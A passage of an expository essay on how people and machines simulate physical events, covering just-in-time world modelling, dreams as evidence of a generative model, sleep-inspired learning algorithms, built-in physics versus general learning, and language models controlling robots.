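Either the mind handles towers with a faster system that has no such limit, or people take shortcuts. They could treat several blocks that tip together as one object, which the experiment with grouped balls suggests would help somewhat. They could stop at the first block that slips, since they then know the tower will not stand. Or they could work through the tower joint by joint, as people seem to do with pulleys. Davis and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which Mary Hegarty tracked people's eyes as they worked out how a system of three pulleys would move. She concluded that people follow causes from one part to the next and don't picture the whole system moving.

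In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) build a working model of one shortcut. Their program starts with only a ball and the floor. It moves the imagined ball one step, checks the real scene for nearby obstacles, adds any it finds to the simulation, and gradually drops those it no longer needs. An older theory holds that people choose the most useful set of objects before they simulate. Chen and colleagues point out that calculating exactly how useful a set is requires simulating the full scene first, which choosing a set was meant to avoid.

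They had 220 people predict where a ball would land after dropping through an array of obstacles, then tested their memory of where the obstacles had been. The program's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.87, and the older theory's at 0.82. A further experiment used obstacles for which the two made different predictions. Some were sure to deflect the ball but made no difference to which bucket it landed in, so the older theory predicts that people will ignore them. People remembered these obstacles well. With its settings unchanged, the program's correlation with people's memory was 0.84, while the older theory's was −0.65.

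Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these scenes had one moving object and a few stationary obstacles. In a collapsing tower, every block can move and push on its neighbours, so a program that adds objects as they become relevant might soon have to include all of them. The model shows how people could simulate a cluttered scene using little memory, but not yet how they could simulate a tower.

Chen and colleagues suggest that robots could also add objects only when needed, because planning programs slow down in cluttered rooms. They compared several methods of planning a path through 40 random mazes, scoring each on path length, computation and the number of objects stored. Adding objects when needed scored best under most assumptions about how much each measure should count. Including every object from the start was better when computation counted heavily and storage counted little, which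 may be true for computers more often than for people.

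## Dreams as evidence of a generative model

Awake people can apparently imagine only one independently moving object at a time, yet many remember dreams of crowded streets and busy rooms. The sleeping brain makes these scenes with very little input from the senses, so some researchers treat dreams as evidence that people have an internal model of the world. Their argument has five steps.

1. During sleep, the eyes are closed and the brain blocks most signals from the other senses.
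2. Sleepers nevertheless see, hear and act in a world.
3. This world must therefore come from inside the brain.
4. Parts of it are new to the sleeper, such as a house they have never visited, so the brain is not just replaying what the senses once recorded.
5. The brain therefore holds something that can generate new scenes.

A generative model fits that description, but it need not be causal, since a model with cause and effect reversed could generate the same dreams. People may also use a different model to judge real glasses when they are awake.

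### Refining the model during sleep

The psychiatrist Allan Hobson and the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed a well-known version of this argument. *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming* (Hobson, Hong and Friston, 2014) proposes that the brain is born with a generator of virtual reality, which experience turns into a predictive model of the world. While people are awake, the model predicts sensory input, and any mismatch corrects it. During rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when people have most of the dreams they report, the model runs almost without correction.

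Hobson and Friston (2012), in *Waking and dreaming consciousness*, argue that the brain also uses this time to simplify the model. Their theory scores a model by a quantity called free energy, where lower is better:

free energy = complexity − accuracy.

Accuracy is how well the model explains sensory input, and complexity is, roughly, how much the model has to assume to explain it. A waking brain can lower the score by explaining its sensations better, though this often makes the model more complicated. A sleeping brain has no new sensations to explain, so it can lower the score only by reducing complexity. Hobson and Friston compare this to a scientist who has finished collecting data and drops the parts of a model that turned out not to matter. For example, someone who has learned separately that mugs, plates and bowls break on a stone floor could replace the three rules with one about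 crockery, which explains the same breakages and also covers jugs.

Their evidence from the brain comes mostly from cats. During REM sleep, bursts of activity called PGO waves appear in a cat's brain stem and in two visual areas. Certain cells in the brain stem fire before each eye movement and the wave that goes with it, so the visual areas receive a signal about the movement before it happens. The order is the same when the cat is awake, but the cells are about six times as excitable in REM sleep. These recordings are good evidence that a sleeping brain predicts its own eye movements, but they don't show that it also predicts what objects will do, or that sleep makes any model simpler.

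Other findings fit the theory less well. Hobson and Friston themselves note that people can take REM-suppressing drugs for long periods without any obvious loss of ability. They suggest that these drugs substitute for REM sleep by boosting the chemical systems that normally rest during it. Shuster, Morehouse and colleagues (2025), in *REM refines and rescues memory representations*, note that researchers have had uneven success replicating the benefits of REM sleep for thinking and memory. They still propose a similar function for it, in which REM sleep strips each memory down to its essentials and makes weak memories about as easy to recall as strong ones. Dreams also aren't confined to REM sleep. Domhoff (2005) cites evidence that at least 10 per cent of reports from other sleep stages resemble those from REM sleep.

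The theory itself also has a gap. In this theory, the brain improves its model by testing predictions against the senses, but the senses provide almost no test during a dream. Windt, Harkness and Lenggenhager (2014) point out in *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* that this might explain why dreams are strange, but not why large parts of them are realistic.

### Signals from sleeping people

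The argument assumes that people have experiences while they are asleep. The philosopher Norman Malcolm thought nobody could verify this, because the only evidence is what people report after waking. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, suggested that the brain might compose dreams without any experience and insert them as memories when the sleeper wakes. His main evidence was dreams whose plots seem to lead up to an outside event that the sleeper couldn't have foreseen. In one experiment, researchers dripped water on a sleeping man's back. He reported that he had been singing in an opera, had seen falling water strike the soprano, and had felt water on his own back when he bent over her.

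Rosen (2013), in *What I make up when I wake up*, argues that lucid dreams refute this view. In a lucid dream, people know that they are dreaming and can often choose what to do. REM sleep paralyses most muscles but spares the eyes, so a dreamer can signal by looking left and right in an agreed pattern. These signals occur only when people go on to report a lucid dream, whereas a well-practised habit should also appear during other kinds of sleep.

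LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo (2018), in *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming*, used such signals to test whether dreaming is more like seeing or imagining. People's eyes move smoothly when they follow a slowly moving object but jump when they follow an imagined one. The team asked seven experienced lucid dreamers to move a thumb slowly in a circle or along a line in a dream and follow it with their eyes. The dreamers repeated the task while awake, once with their eyes open and once with their eyes closed, following an imagined thumb.

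Six participants followed a moving thumb with their eyes while dreaming, 27 times in total. When they traced circles, their eyes glided for about 22 percentage points more of the time in dreams than in imagination, and for about 25 points more when they saw a real thumb than when they imagined one. The difference between dreaming and seeing was not statistically significant. One woman also imagined following a moving thumb during a lucid dream, and her eyes jumped, as they do in waking imagination. One man who didn't realise he was asleep dreamed that he was practising the task in the laboratory, and his eyes glided without jumping.

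With so few people, a real difference between dreaming and seeing could easily have gone unnoticed. The target was also the dreamer's own thumb, so the eyes might have followed the brain's plan for moving the arm instead of a picture of a thumb. A target that moved by itself, such as a passing boat, would be a better test of dreamed vision.

Newer experiments go beyond prearranged tasks by asking people questions while they sleep. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* reports that six of 36 people across four laboratories answered correctly, 29 times in all. NSF's *Scientists break through the wall of sleep to the untapped world* describes one exchange, in which a sleeping man heard "eight minus six" and answered "two". These answers don't rely on what people remember after waking, which removes Malcolm's objection for lucid dreams, but ordinary dreams remain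 much harder to check.

### Walking without having walked

Someone paralysed from birth has no memory of walking to replay in a dream. *Paraplegics walk in their dreams* (Jarrett, 2011) describes a study in which Marie-Thérèse Saurat and others asked 15 people with paralysed legs, five of them paralysed from birth, to keep a dream diary for six weeks. All but one dreamed at least once of moving their legs, including all five who had never walked. One of the five, aged 22, dreamed of walking to a night club to go dancing. Voluntary leg movements appeared in 38 per cent of the paralysed people's dreams and 29 per cent of the dreams of a comparison group without paralysis.

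The researchers suggest that people may inherit a programme for walking, or may learn the movements by watching others. Watching better explains dreams of cycling, since people have hardly had time to evolve a programme for it. Either way, a brain seems able to generate an activity that its body has never performed. But a diary can't show whether dreamed walking feels like real walking, and someone who has never walked can't compare the two. The dreamers may mostly have seen themselves walk. *Dreaming as mind wandering* (Fox, Nijeboer and colleagues, 2013) reports that people mention touch in only about 1 per cent of dream reports, though they report more bodily sensations when researchers ask about them specifically.

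Dreams also reflect the senses a person has. *Mental Imagery in Dreams of Congenitally Blind People* (2023) found more sound, touch, smell and taste in the dreams of people born blind than in those of sighted people, as one would expect if experience shapes the model. The study also found some visual imagery in blind people's dreams, contrary to some earlier research. This finding is hard to interpret because people who have never seen may use visual words to describe their sense of where things are.

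### Impossible scenes and unreliable reports

Dreams often contain things that couldn't happen, but these count against a model that respects physics only if they break physical laws. Fox and colleagues give estimates of 32 to 71 per cent for the share of dream reports with bizarre or impossible elements, depending on the scoring rules and on whether the dreamer or someone else does the scoring. "Bizarre" includes unlikely social situations and sudden changes of place. A dream in which a man has his neighbour's face is bizarre but doesn't break any law of motion. Only about 8 per cent of reports mention flying, floating, acceleration or similar sensations, and some of those could describe an ordinary car ride.

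Neither impossible nor realistic dreams are strong evidence about whether the brain has a model of physics. A brain with such a model could still dream of impossible scenes, just as a video game's physics engine can run with gravity switched off. About 20 per cent of reports of waking mind-wandering also contain bizarre or fanciful elements, and people who daydream about flying still know that they would fall off a roof. Realistic dreams could come from association alone, since someone who has seen many glasses fall could dream of another one without a physics model.

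Dream reports are also unreliable. Rosen argues that people partly make them up on waking, because they forget dreams quickly and struggle to make sense of strange ones. When people retell odd stories heard while awake, they tend to leave out or explain away the supernatural parts. If they do the same with dreams, estimates of bizarre content could be too low. People may also invent links between unconnected scenes when they wake, which would make dreams seem to follow cause and effect more closely than they did.

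A dream that Hobson recorded includes both good and bad causal reasoning. He dreamed that he had arranged a series of executions by rifle, but he didn't recall hearing a shot or seeing anyone fall, so the shootings seem to have lacked their most obvious effects. Later in the dream, he was holding a crude rifle fastened together with screws. He reasoned, sensibly, that he could take it apart and hide the pieces, and he worried that the police would look under the mattresses.

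Lucid dreamers report that text and clocks change on a second look and that hands may have the wrong number of fingers, according to The Transmitter's essay *Watching the mind build a world*. Nautilus' *What makes us lucid dream?*, an interview with Péter Simor, attributes such changes to the lack of input from the senses. Without that input to constrain its guesses, the brain may identify a woman in a dream as the dreamer's sister, then a girlfriend, then the dreamer's mother.

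Some drift would happen even if the brain ran a good physics engine. Suppose the engine misplaces an object by about a centimetre, in a random direction, at each step and takes ten steps a second. The total of independent errors grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after ten minutes (6,000 steps) the object would typically be about 77 centimetres out of place. A waking person corrects such errors by looking. Drift could explain a cup that has moved, but not an extra finger. The essay in The Transmitter suggests that dreams may preserve the meaning and function of things better than their exact appearance, so that a hand remains a hand while its details change. Such a model might still predict roughly where a hand will go, just as ADEPT's crude shapes were enough to predict roughly where toys would go.

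### Closing one's eyes in a dream

Dream reports mostly show which things occur together in dreams. Testing whether a dream follows a causal rule requires an intervention, which lucid dreamers can make. In *Using Real-time Reporting to Investigate Visual Experiences in Dreams*, Konkoly, Al-Youssef and colleagues tested the familiar rule that closing one's eyes makes the view disappear. They recruited 13 lucid dreamers, four of whom had narcolepsy, a disorder that causes severe sleepiness and frequent lucid dreams. The dreamers opened and closed the eyes of their dream bodies and used patterns of sniffs or, in some cases, facial twitches to report what happened. Eleven sent 150 signals during REM sleep.

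| Dreamers | Still saw something with dream-eyes open | Still saw something with dream-eyes closed |
|---|---|---|
| Without narcolepsy | 13 of 16 times | 2 of 8 times |
| With narcolepsy | 8 of 8 times | 11 of 17 times |
| All | 21 of 24 times | 13 of 25 times |

Dreams partly follow the rule that closing the eyes blocks sight. Closing the dream-eyes made a difference, but dreams broke the rule about half the time. Some dreamers went on seeing the same scene. One dreamer sometimes found a different room on reopening the dream-eyes, and in another dream the picture never came back. In terms of Balaban and Ullman's split between physics and graphics, the picture in a dream doesn't always depend on the state of the dreamer's body.

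Konkoly and colleagues suggest that expectations explain part of the pattern. People with narcolepsy often see vivid images soon after closing their eyes while awake, so they may not expect darkness. If so, their dreams follow a causal rule learned from their own experience. But the dreamers also knew what the experiment was about, and an expectation of darkness could produce darkness without any model of eyelids. The essay in The Transmitter reports that lucid dreamers can make an object appear by expecting to find it behind a door.

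Windt and colleagues ran a similar test with tickling. People can hardly tickle themselves when awake, and the usual explanation is that the brain predicts the effects of its own movements and dampens the sensation. Seven lucid dreamers tickled their own feet in a dream and asked a dream character to do it too. They rated both touches about equally ticklish, and about as weak as tickling themselves while awake. This may be because the same brain generates both touches and can predict both, but seven people answering online questionnaires are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

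A dropped stone would be a better test of dreamed physics. An object falls from a height h in a time t = √(2h/g), where g is the strength of gravity, so a stone takes about 2 seconds from 20 metres and 4 seconds from 80. A lucid dreamer could drop a stone from a cliff and signal when it leaves the hand and when it lands. If dreams follow the physics of falling, a cliff four times as high should double the time. A dreamer who only expected falls from higher cliffs to take longer would have no particular reason to produce that ratio. The dreamer would have to judge the heights, though, and a dreamed cliff might change between glances.

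### Whether waking judgments use the same model

LaBerge and colleagues' result could be evidence for or against the idea that dreams and waking judgments share a model. In their experiment, dreaming resembled sight and differed from imagination. Predicting that a vase will fall is closer to imagination than to sight, because it means representing something that hasn't happened yet. LaBerge and colleagues suggest that dreaming and imagining activate the same visual areas, but that imagining does so more weakly, partly because it has to compete with signals from the eyes. Brain scans support part of this explanation, since imagining a face activates an area that also responds to real faces. But dreaming and imagining could share visual areas without sharing the rules for what happens next.

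Fox and colleagues compared brain scans from REM sleep with scans of people resting, when minds usually wander. They found large overlaps in areas linked to memory and to thinking about oneself, and argued that dreaming is an intensified form of mind-wandering. On this view, dreams draw on the ability to make up scenes and stories, which needn't include precise predictions about moving objects. Scans of a lucid dreamer watching a vase teeter would be much better evidence of a shared model if the physics network showed the same pattern as it does for real teetering objects.

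### Learning from generated scenes

Several theories explain how a brain could learn from its dreams. Most of their support comes from simulated networks. Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed in 1983 that REM sleep removes unwanted associations. A network that stores many overlapping memories also acquires false ones, which mix parts of the real ones. In their account, random bursts from the brain stem set off these mixtures during REM sleep, and the brain weakens whatever connections produced them. In the same year, John Hopfield and others simulated this *unlearning* in a network whose units are either on (+1) or off (−1). They let the network settle from a random starting state and then changed each connection by

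w_ij ← w_ij − ε s_i s_j,

where w_ij is the connection between units i and j, s_i and s_j are their settled states, and ε is a small number. Connections between units that agree become weaker. Repeating this a limited number of times made the real memories easier to recover. Crick and Mitchison also pointed to the echidna, a mammal with a large cortex that seemed to have no REM sleep and so might need the extra brain to store its memories without unlearning. Later recordings found signs of REM sleep in echidnas too.

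The *wake–sleep algorithm*, which Geoffrey Hinton and others published in 1995, uses generated scenes as practice in recognising things. A network has one set of connections that turns a picture x into an internal code z, and another set that turns a code into a picture. The two phases are:

- wake: take a real x, infer z, and adjust the generating connections to raise log p(x, z);
- sleep: generate z and then x, and adjust the recognising connections to raise log q(z | x).

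Here p is the probability that the generating connections give to a code and picture together, and q is the probability that the recognising connections give to the code for a picture. When the network picks its code for a seven and draws a picture from it, the code is already known, so the recognising connections can learn to recover it from the picture. Real pictures come without known codes. Hinton and colleagues trained networks on small images of handwritten digits, and the networks learned to generate digits of their own, which is evidence that the method works in machines. As an account of dreaming, the method differs from Hobson and Friston's theory because the generating connections improve only during the wake phase.

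The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed in 2021 that dreams prevent *overfitting*, which happens when a learner fits the quirks of its examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Someone who had only stacked the same six plates might learn facts about those plates instead of how to stack. Engineers often reduce overfitting by distorting the training examples, and Hoel argues that strange dreams do the same for people. He cites the finding that people who play Tetris for hours tend to see falling pieces as they fall asleep, since so much repetition should cause overfitting. But people would also see the pieces if the brain were just replaying the day. A direct test would check whether dreaming improves performance on new problems more than on practised ones, beyond the effect of dreamless sleep.

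The most detailed simulation is in Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues (2022), in *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming*. Their network also has a recognising part and a generating part, and it goes through three phases:

- While awake, it learns to reconstruct real pictures, stores their codes, and learns to label them as coming from outside.
- In simulated non-REM sleep, it regenerates a picture from one stored code, covers parts of the picture, and learns to recover the original code.
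- In simulated REM sleep, it mixes several stored codes with random noise and generates a new picture. The recognising part learns to label this picture as coming from inside, while the generating part learns to make pictures that the recognising part labels as coming from outside.

The team then tested how well a simple classifier could identify what a picture showed from the codes. It was right for about 59 per cent of photographs from ten categories and 79 per cent of pictures of house numbers. Without the REM phase, the codes improved much more slowly and never became as good. They also improved more slowly when each REM picture came from a single memory instead of a mixture, which fits the idea that the strangeness of dreams is useful. Leaving out the non-REM phase made the network worse at recognising partly covered objects.

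These results come from a simulated network trained on still pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. It learned to generate plausible pictures of cars but could not learn what happens when a car hits a wall. Deperrois and colleagues predict that depriving animals of REM sleep would make object representations harder to read from their brain activity, which researchers could test.

Benjamin and Kording (2023) propose in *A role for cortical interneurons as adversarial discriminators* that small, locally connected brain cells might tell real input from generated input. When one of these cells is active together with a cell that connects to it, the connection would strengthen if the animal is awake and weaken if it is dreaming. Crick and Mitchison's unlearning also relies mainly on weakening connections between active cells, though for a different purpose. In simulations, Benjamin and Kording's method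 worked well in networks whose units connect back to one another but scaled poorly to large networks, which is a serious problem for a theory of the brain.

### Machines that "dream"

In machine learning, a network's "dreams" are usually just samples from its generative model. Benjamin and Kording, for instance, use "dreamed" for the inputs that a network produces from a random internal code. The wake–sleep algorithm can switch between its phases thousands of times, and nothing in it corresponds to a night's sleep. DeepDream, a program that Google engineers released in 2015, is even less like dreaming, because it alters a photograph to strengthen patterns that an image-recognition network already detects in it.

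Engineers also say that an agent "dreams" when it practises on sequences generated by its own world model. When such an agent does well, that is evidence that a learner can benefit from experience it has generated. For people to benefit from dreams in the same way, dreams would have to change the brain in ways that improve what people do when awake, and they would have to be accurate in the respects the brain learns from. A brain that learned physics from dreams in which rifles make no sound would learn it badly, so any theory in which dreams train people's predictions must explain which parts of a dream the brain learns from.

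## Building simulators and theories into learning systems

A designer can write physics directly into a machine, as ADEPT's designers did, so that it doesn't have to learn physics from scenes it has generated. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued more generally for machines that start a task with this kind of knowledge. In their view, most deep learning finds patterns that predict a label or a reward, while people build causal models they can use to explain events, imagine alternatives and make plans.

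Lake and colleagues call the knowledge that children bring to learning "start-up software". It includes intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Someone who sees an expert player steer around the birds in a video game can conclude that birds are dangerous without touching one. Lake and colleagues doubt that a list of cues could replace this understanding. For example, the cue that blocking someone's way to a box is unkind fails when the box contains something harmful. People add to their start-up software by building new causal models out of familiar parts.

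### Learning Frostbite

The main example is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. In 2015, a neural network called the deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play 49 Atari games and reached human level on 29 of them. The DQN is *model-free*, which means that it chooses actions from learned associations without predicting their consequences step by step, such as where an ice floe will be next. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and picks the action with the highest value.

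The DQN played Frostbite for the equivalent of 924 hours but scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. An improved version eventually reached 83 per cent of the professional's score, but after two hours it was barely better than random play. After watching two minutes of expert play, two of the paper's authors each beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice.

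One objection is that the comparison is unfair, because people have years of experience with moving objects and the DQN started with none. Lake and colleagues agree, and say this difference is their point. They think it matters whether the learner has this knowledge when the task begins, but take no position on whether it is innate, learned earlier or written in by an engineer.

The better argument in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" is about changes of goal. A person who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to lose as fast as possible, or to beat a friend by just a few points. A deep Q-network trained on the game can't, because its Q-values depend on the old goal. A planner can reuse a model of how the game works for a new goal, because that model doesn't depend on the goal.

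### Trying out tools in a simulator

Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019), in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, tested this idea on physical puzzles. In their Virtual Tools game, the player puts one of three oddly shaped objects into a scene, and then everything starts to move. The aim is to get a red object into a green area. Their program, called Sample, Simulate, Update, works as follows:

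1. It picks a movable object in the scene, a tool at random, and a position for the tool above or below the object.
2. It runs the scene four times in a physics engine with noisy collisions and scores the result.
3. If the score is high enough, it tries the action in the real game. If it has considered more than five actions without finding a good one, it tries the best so far.
4. It shifts its preferences towards tools and positions that scored well, whether in the simulator or in the game, and samples again, mostly from these preferences.

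The score measures how much difference the tool makes:

score = 1 − (closest distance to the goal with the tool) / (closest distance without it),

where the distance with the tool is the average over the four runs. If the red ball would get no nearer than 10 centimetres by itself and the tool brings it to within 2 centimetres on average, the score is 0.8.

On 20 levels, 94 people needed an average of 4.48 attempts per level and the program needed 4.24. Levels that took people more attempts also tended to take the program more (correlation of 0.71). When Allen and colleagues replaced the sampling rule and the simulator with a DQN that had practised on 4,500 other levels, the program did barely better than placing tools at random.

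The simulator had a large advantage over the DQN because it contained the physics that the DQN had to learn. Practice on 4,500 levels was not enough for a model-free network of that kind, but the result doesn't show what a larger network with more varied practice could do. The evidence about people is stronger. The program matched them less well without its simulator, and letting it adjust its physics during the game didn't improve the match, so people seem to start the game already knowing the physics they need. On ten new levels with 50 new people, the unchanged program's attempts correlated with theirs at 0.85.

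The program also usually failed where people found the answer easy. In one level, a tool fits exactly into a hole, and many people notice this quickly. The program solved the level only 10 per cent of the time, since it can't detect that a tool fits without simulating it. In another, the player should first work out that a ball has to get over a barrier. The program solved this level 8 per cent of the time because it reasons only forwards. People apparently use visible features and subgoals to decide what to simulate.

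### Inferring the rules of a game

Allen and colleagues' program starts with its physics, but a new game may have rules that nobody has told the player. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built a system called EMPA that works the rules out. It writes each guess about them as a short program, which specifies:

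- how each kind of object moves, for example two squares to the right at every step;
- what happens when two kinds of object touch, for example that one pushes or destroys the other;
- what ends the game, for example that the player wins when no blue objects remain.

EMPA uses Bayes' rule to judge these programs, as in the blicket experiments, and starts by treating them all as equally probable. Ten kinds of object allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ programs. But EMPA assumes that any given pair of kinds always interacts in the same way, so a single collision can rule out most of the rules for that pair. It therefore seeks out pairs it hasn't yet seen touch.

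EMPA chooses its moves by searching through sequences of actions, which it simulates with the most probable program. It scores each simulated state for reaching the goal, completing a step towards it, and getting closer to such a step.

Tsividis and colleagues had 300 people each play six games from a set of 90. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could guess that a key opens a door. They measured learning efficiency as

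κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

A player who finishes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. A player who finishes two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.0000032, about 1,560 times less. EMPA came within a factor of ten of people's efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and did better than people on about two-thirds. An improved DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a handful of times, while the DQN typically ran into them hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them.

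Rule-learning alone doesn't explain EMPA's success. A version that explored at random instead of seeking informative collisions failed about as many games as the DQN did. The way EMPA explores is stronger evidence about people than its average efficiency, because differences between EMPA and people cancel out in the average. For instance, EMPA reacts faster than people but lacks their knowledge that games usually have only one way to win.

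EMPA also had two advantages it wouldn't have in the real world. It received a list of objects and positions instead of pixels, and the designers had written the games in the same language that EMPA uses for its guesses, so the correct rules were usually among its candidates. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that match the system's assumptions less closely.

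### Running physics backwards

A physics engine normally calculates how objects will move from their properties. Someone watching a box slide across a floor has to do the reverse and infer the friction from the movement. *Galileo* describes a system that makes this kind of inference from real videos. It guesses an object's mass, friction and shape, simulates the motion in a three-dimensional physics engine, and compares the result with the video. It then repeatedly makes small changes to the guess using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which always accepts changes that fit better and occasionally accepts ones that fit worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

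Suppose a box starts sliding at 2 metres per second and stops after 1 metre. The distance it slides is

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is the starting speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the strength of gravity. With a guess of μ = 0.4, the simulated box stops after 0.51 metres, which is too soon. With 0.3 it stops after 0.68 metres, and with 0.2 after 1.02, so the guesses settle near 0.2. In this case one could solve the formula directly, but no such shortcut exists once the box hits other objects and they hit each other. Mass doesn't appear in the formula at all, so the slide reveals nothing about how heavy the box is. For that, the system needs to see a collision.

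Repeated simulation is slow, so *Galileo* also tests a neural network that predicts physical properties directly from an image. Lake and colleagues recommend this approach of using fast pattern recognition to support a slower causal model. *Galileo* reports accuracy comparable to people's, though people could reach that accuracy by remembering how heavy such objects usually are.

### Language models that set up the simulation

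A physics engine still needs a description of the scene, and language models can now help write it. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, PiLoT, that turns a sentence into a program with random steps. "A heavy vase stands near the edge of the shelf" doesn't specify how heavy or how near, so the program draws many scenes that fit the words, and a physics engine runs each one. This partly answers Davis and colleagues' objection that people reason from descriptions too vague to simulate, though a program simulating an eel, for example, would still have to generate possible swimming motions.

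Hu and colleagues' own system helps a person or a robot decide where to put something down. A model that interprets pictures estimates physical properties of each object, such as mass and friction, with a measure of its confidence. The system then simulates each placement many times, using different values that fit those estimates. Suppose a shelf slopes by 15 degrees. A cup on it slides if its friction coefficient is below tan 15°, or about 0.27. A single simulation using a best estimate of 0.35 predicts that the cup will stay. But if all values between 0.2 and 0.5 are equally likely, the cup slides in about 23 per cent of simulations, and a cautious robot would look for another place.

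The system simulates 1,024 such worlds in about 2.2 seconds. In controlled tests, however, Hu and colleagues set the physical values by hand to isolate the effect of simulating many possibilities, so these tests don't show how well the model estimates them.

Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, tested when simulation helps models answer questions about fluids and bouncing balls. The models either reasoned in words or first simulated what would happen, using a video generator rather than a physics engine. On counterfactual questions about fluids, simulation was 10 percentage points more accurate than reasoning in words with Gemini 3 Pro, and 17 points more accurate with a much smaller model. On questions about the properties of bouncing balls, reasoning in words was more accurate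 by as much as 27 points. The likely reason is that inferring a property requires comparing many simulations, as *Galileo* does, while this system ran the scene forward.

The researchers then trained a small network to choose a method from the question and the first frame of the video. Its training target was

y = p(sim) / (p(sim) + p(words)),

where the two terms are how often each method had answered that question correctly. The system simulates only if the network's prediction exceeds 0.53, which is slightly above one half because simulation costs more. With Gemini 3 Pro, it sent 48 per cent of counterfactual questions to the simulator and 28 per cent of property questions, and it was more accurate on average than either method alone. It is also a working answer to a problem that Li and colleagues left open in their marble experiment, namely how anyone could know whether a simulation is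 worthwhile before running it. A learner can remember which sorts of question it helped with, though whether people do this is another matter.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that building in human knowledge is a mistake in the long run. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that it always helps at first, then stops helping and even holds research back, until a general method with far more computation overtakes it. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Sutton says designers should not build in "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", among other things, which covers much of what Lake and colleagues want machines to know.

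The history supports part of this argument better than the rest. Chess and Go programs search using the exact rules of the game, which are built in, so they contain a perfect simulator. The human knowledge that failed was about how to play well. Allen and colleagues' program and EMPA also use search, which is one of the two general methods that Sutton recommends (the other is learning). But any physics engine that a designer writes only approximates the physical world, and a learned one might eventually be better. Sutton also accepts convolution, a network design that treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture, so the dispute is partly about how much to build in.

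Some evidence from robotics supports Sutton's side. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a robotics expert says he had expected robots to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. He then learned that a company's robots had done both using only vision, after more video demonstrations.

General-purpose language models can now control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes tests from November 2026 in which such models steered a simulated humanoid with 29 joints through ten tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra had perfect scores on playing a melody on a toy piano,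 adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across 90 episodes with all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models rank first and second on the company's index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

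### Where built-in structure still pays

These results show that a language model can learn a new task from only five practice episodes, about as quickly as Lake and colleagues said people do. Like people, it starts with prior knowledge, which it gets from training on an enormous amount of material. EMPA's huge advantage was over learners that knew nothing. Built-in physics therefore saves the most data for a small system, or in situations so unusual that little training material exists.

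Reliability is a better reason to build structure in. People can check every step of a physics engine's prediction, and if its description of the scene is right, the engine will not let a cup pass through a shelf because the scene looks unfamiliar. By contrast, the best language model failed 39 of its 100 episodes in the humanoid tests. *Robot-Use Agents* warns that such models pause for a long time between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

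But engineered systems are reliable only in the conditions their designers planned for. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of controlling a real two-armed robot. On the harder test of picking out the right object, GPT-6 Astra, working from camera images, succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a conventional control system. Each attempt with Astra cost about $5.

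The language models also cover a much wider range of situations. EMPA can't represent a game in which a magnet pulls something from across the board, because in its language one object can affect another only by touching it. Combining a general model with built-in skills can provide both range and reliability, but the result depends on how they are connected. When Astra had to choose among ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded only 25 per cent of the time, even on Toropov's simpler test. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected a version of the same model to a real humanoid robot's walking, picking and drawer-opening skills, and added a memory of where things are. The model also receives camera images and feedback on whether each action worked, so it can change its plan after a failure. In a kitchen it had neither seen nor been trained for, the robot put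 away bags of coffee, threw out spoiled milk and fetched medicine that was out of view when it started.

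## Agents that learn inside their own world model

Tsividis and colleagues' EMPA learns the rules of a game, but its designers wrote the language it uses to express them. An agent can also learn its whole simulator, or world model, from experience and then practise inside it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that engineers use "world model" both for video generators and for systems that predict observations and actions together. To choose an action, an agent needs a model that takes actions as input, so that it can compare their results. In Pearl's terms, what would happen after each action is a question about intervention.

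Agents that practise in a world model usually repeat a cycle:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
2. An encoder compresses each observation into a latent representation, z.
3. A predictor learns from the stored experience to turn the current z and an action into the next z and the next reward.
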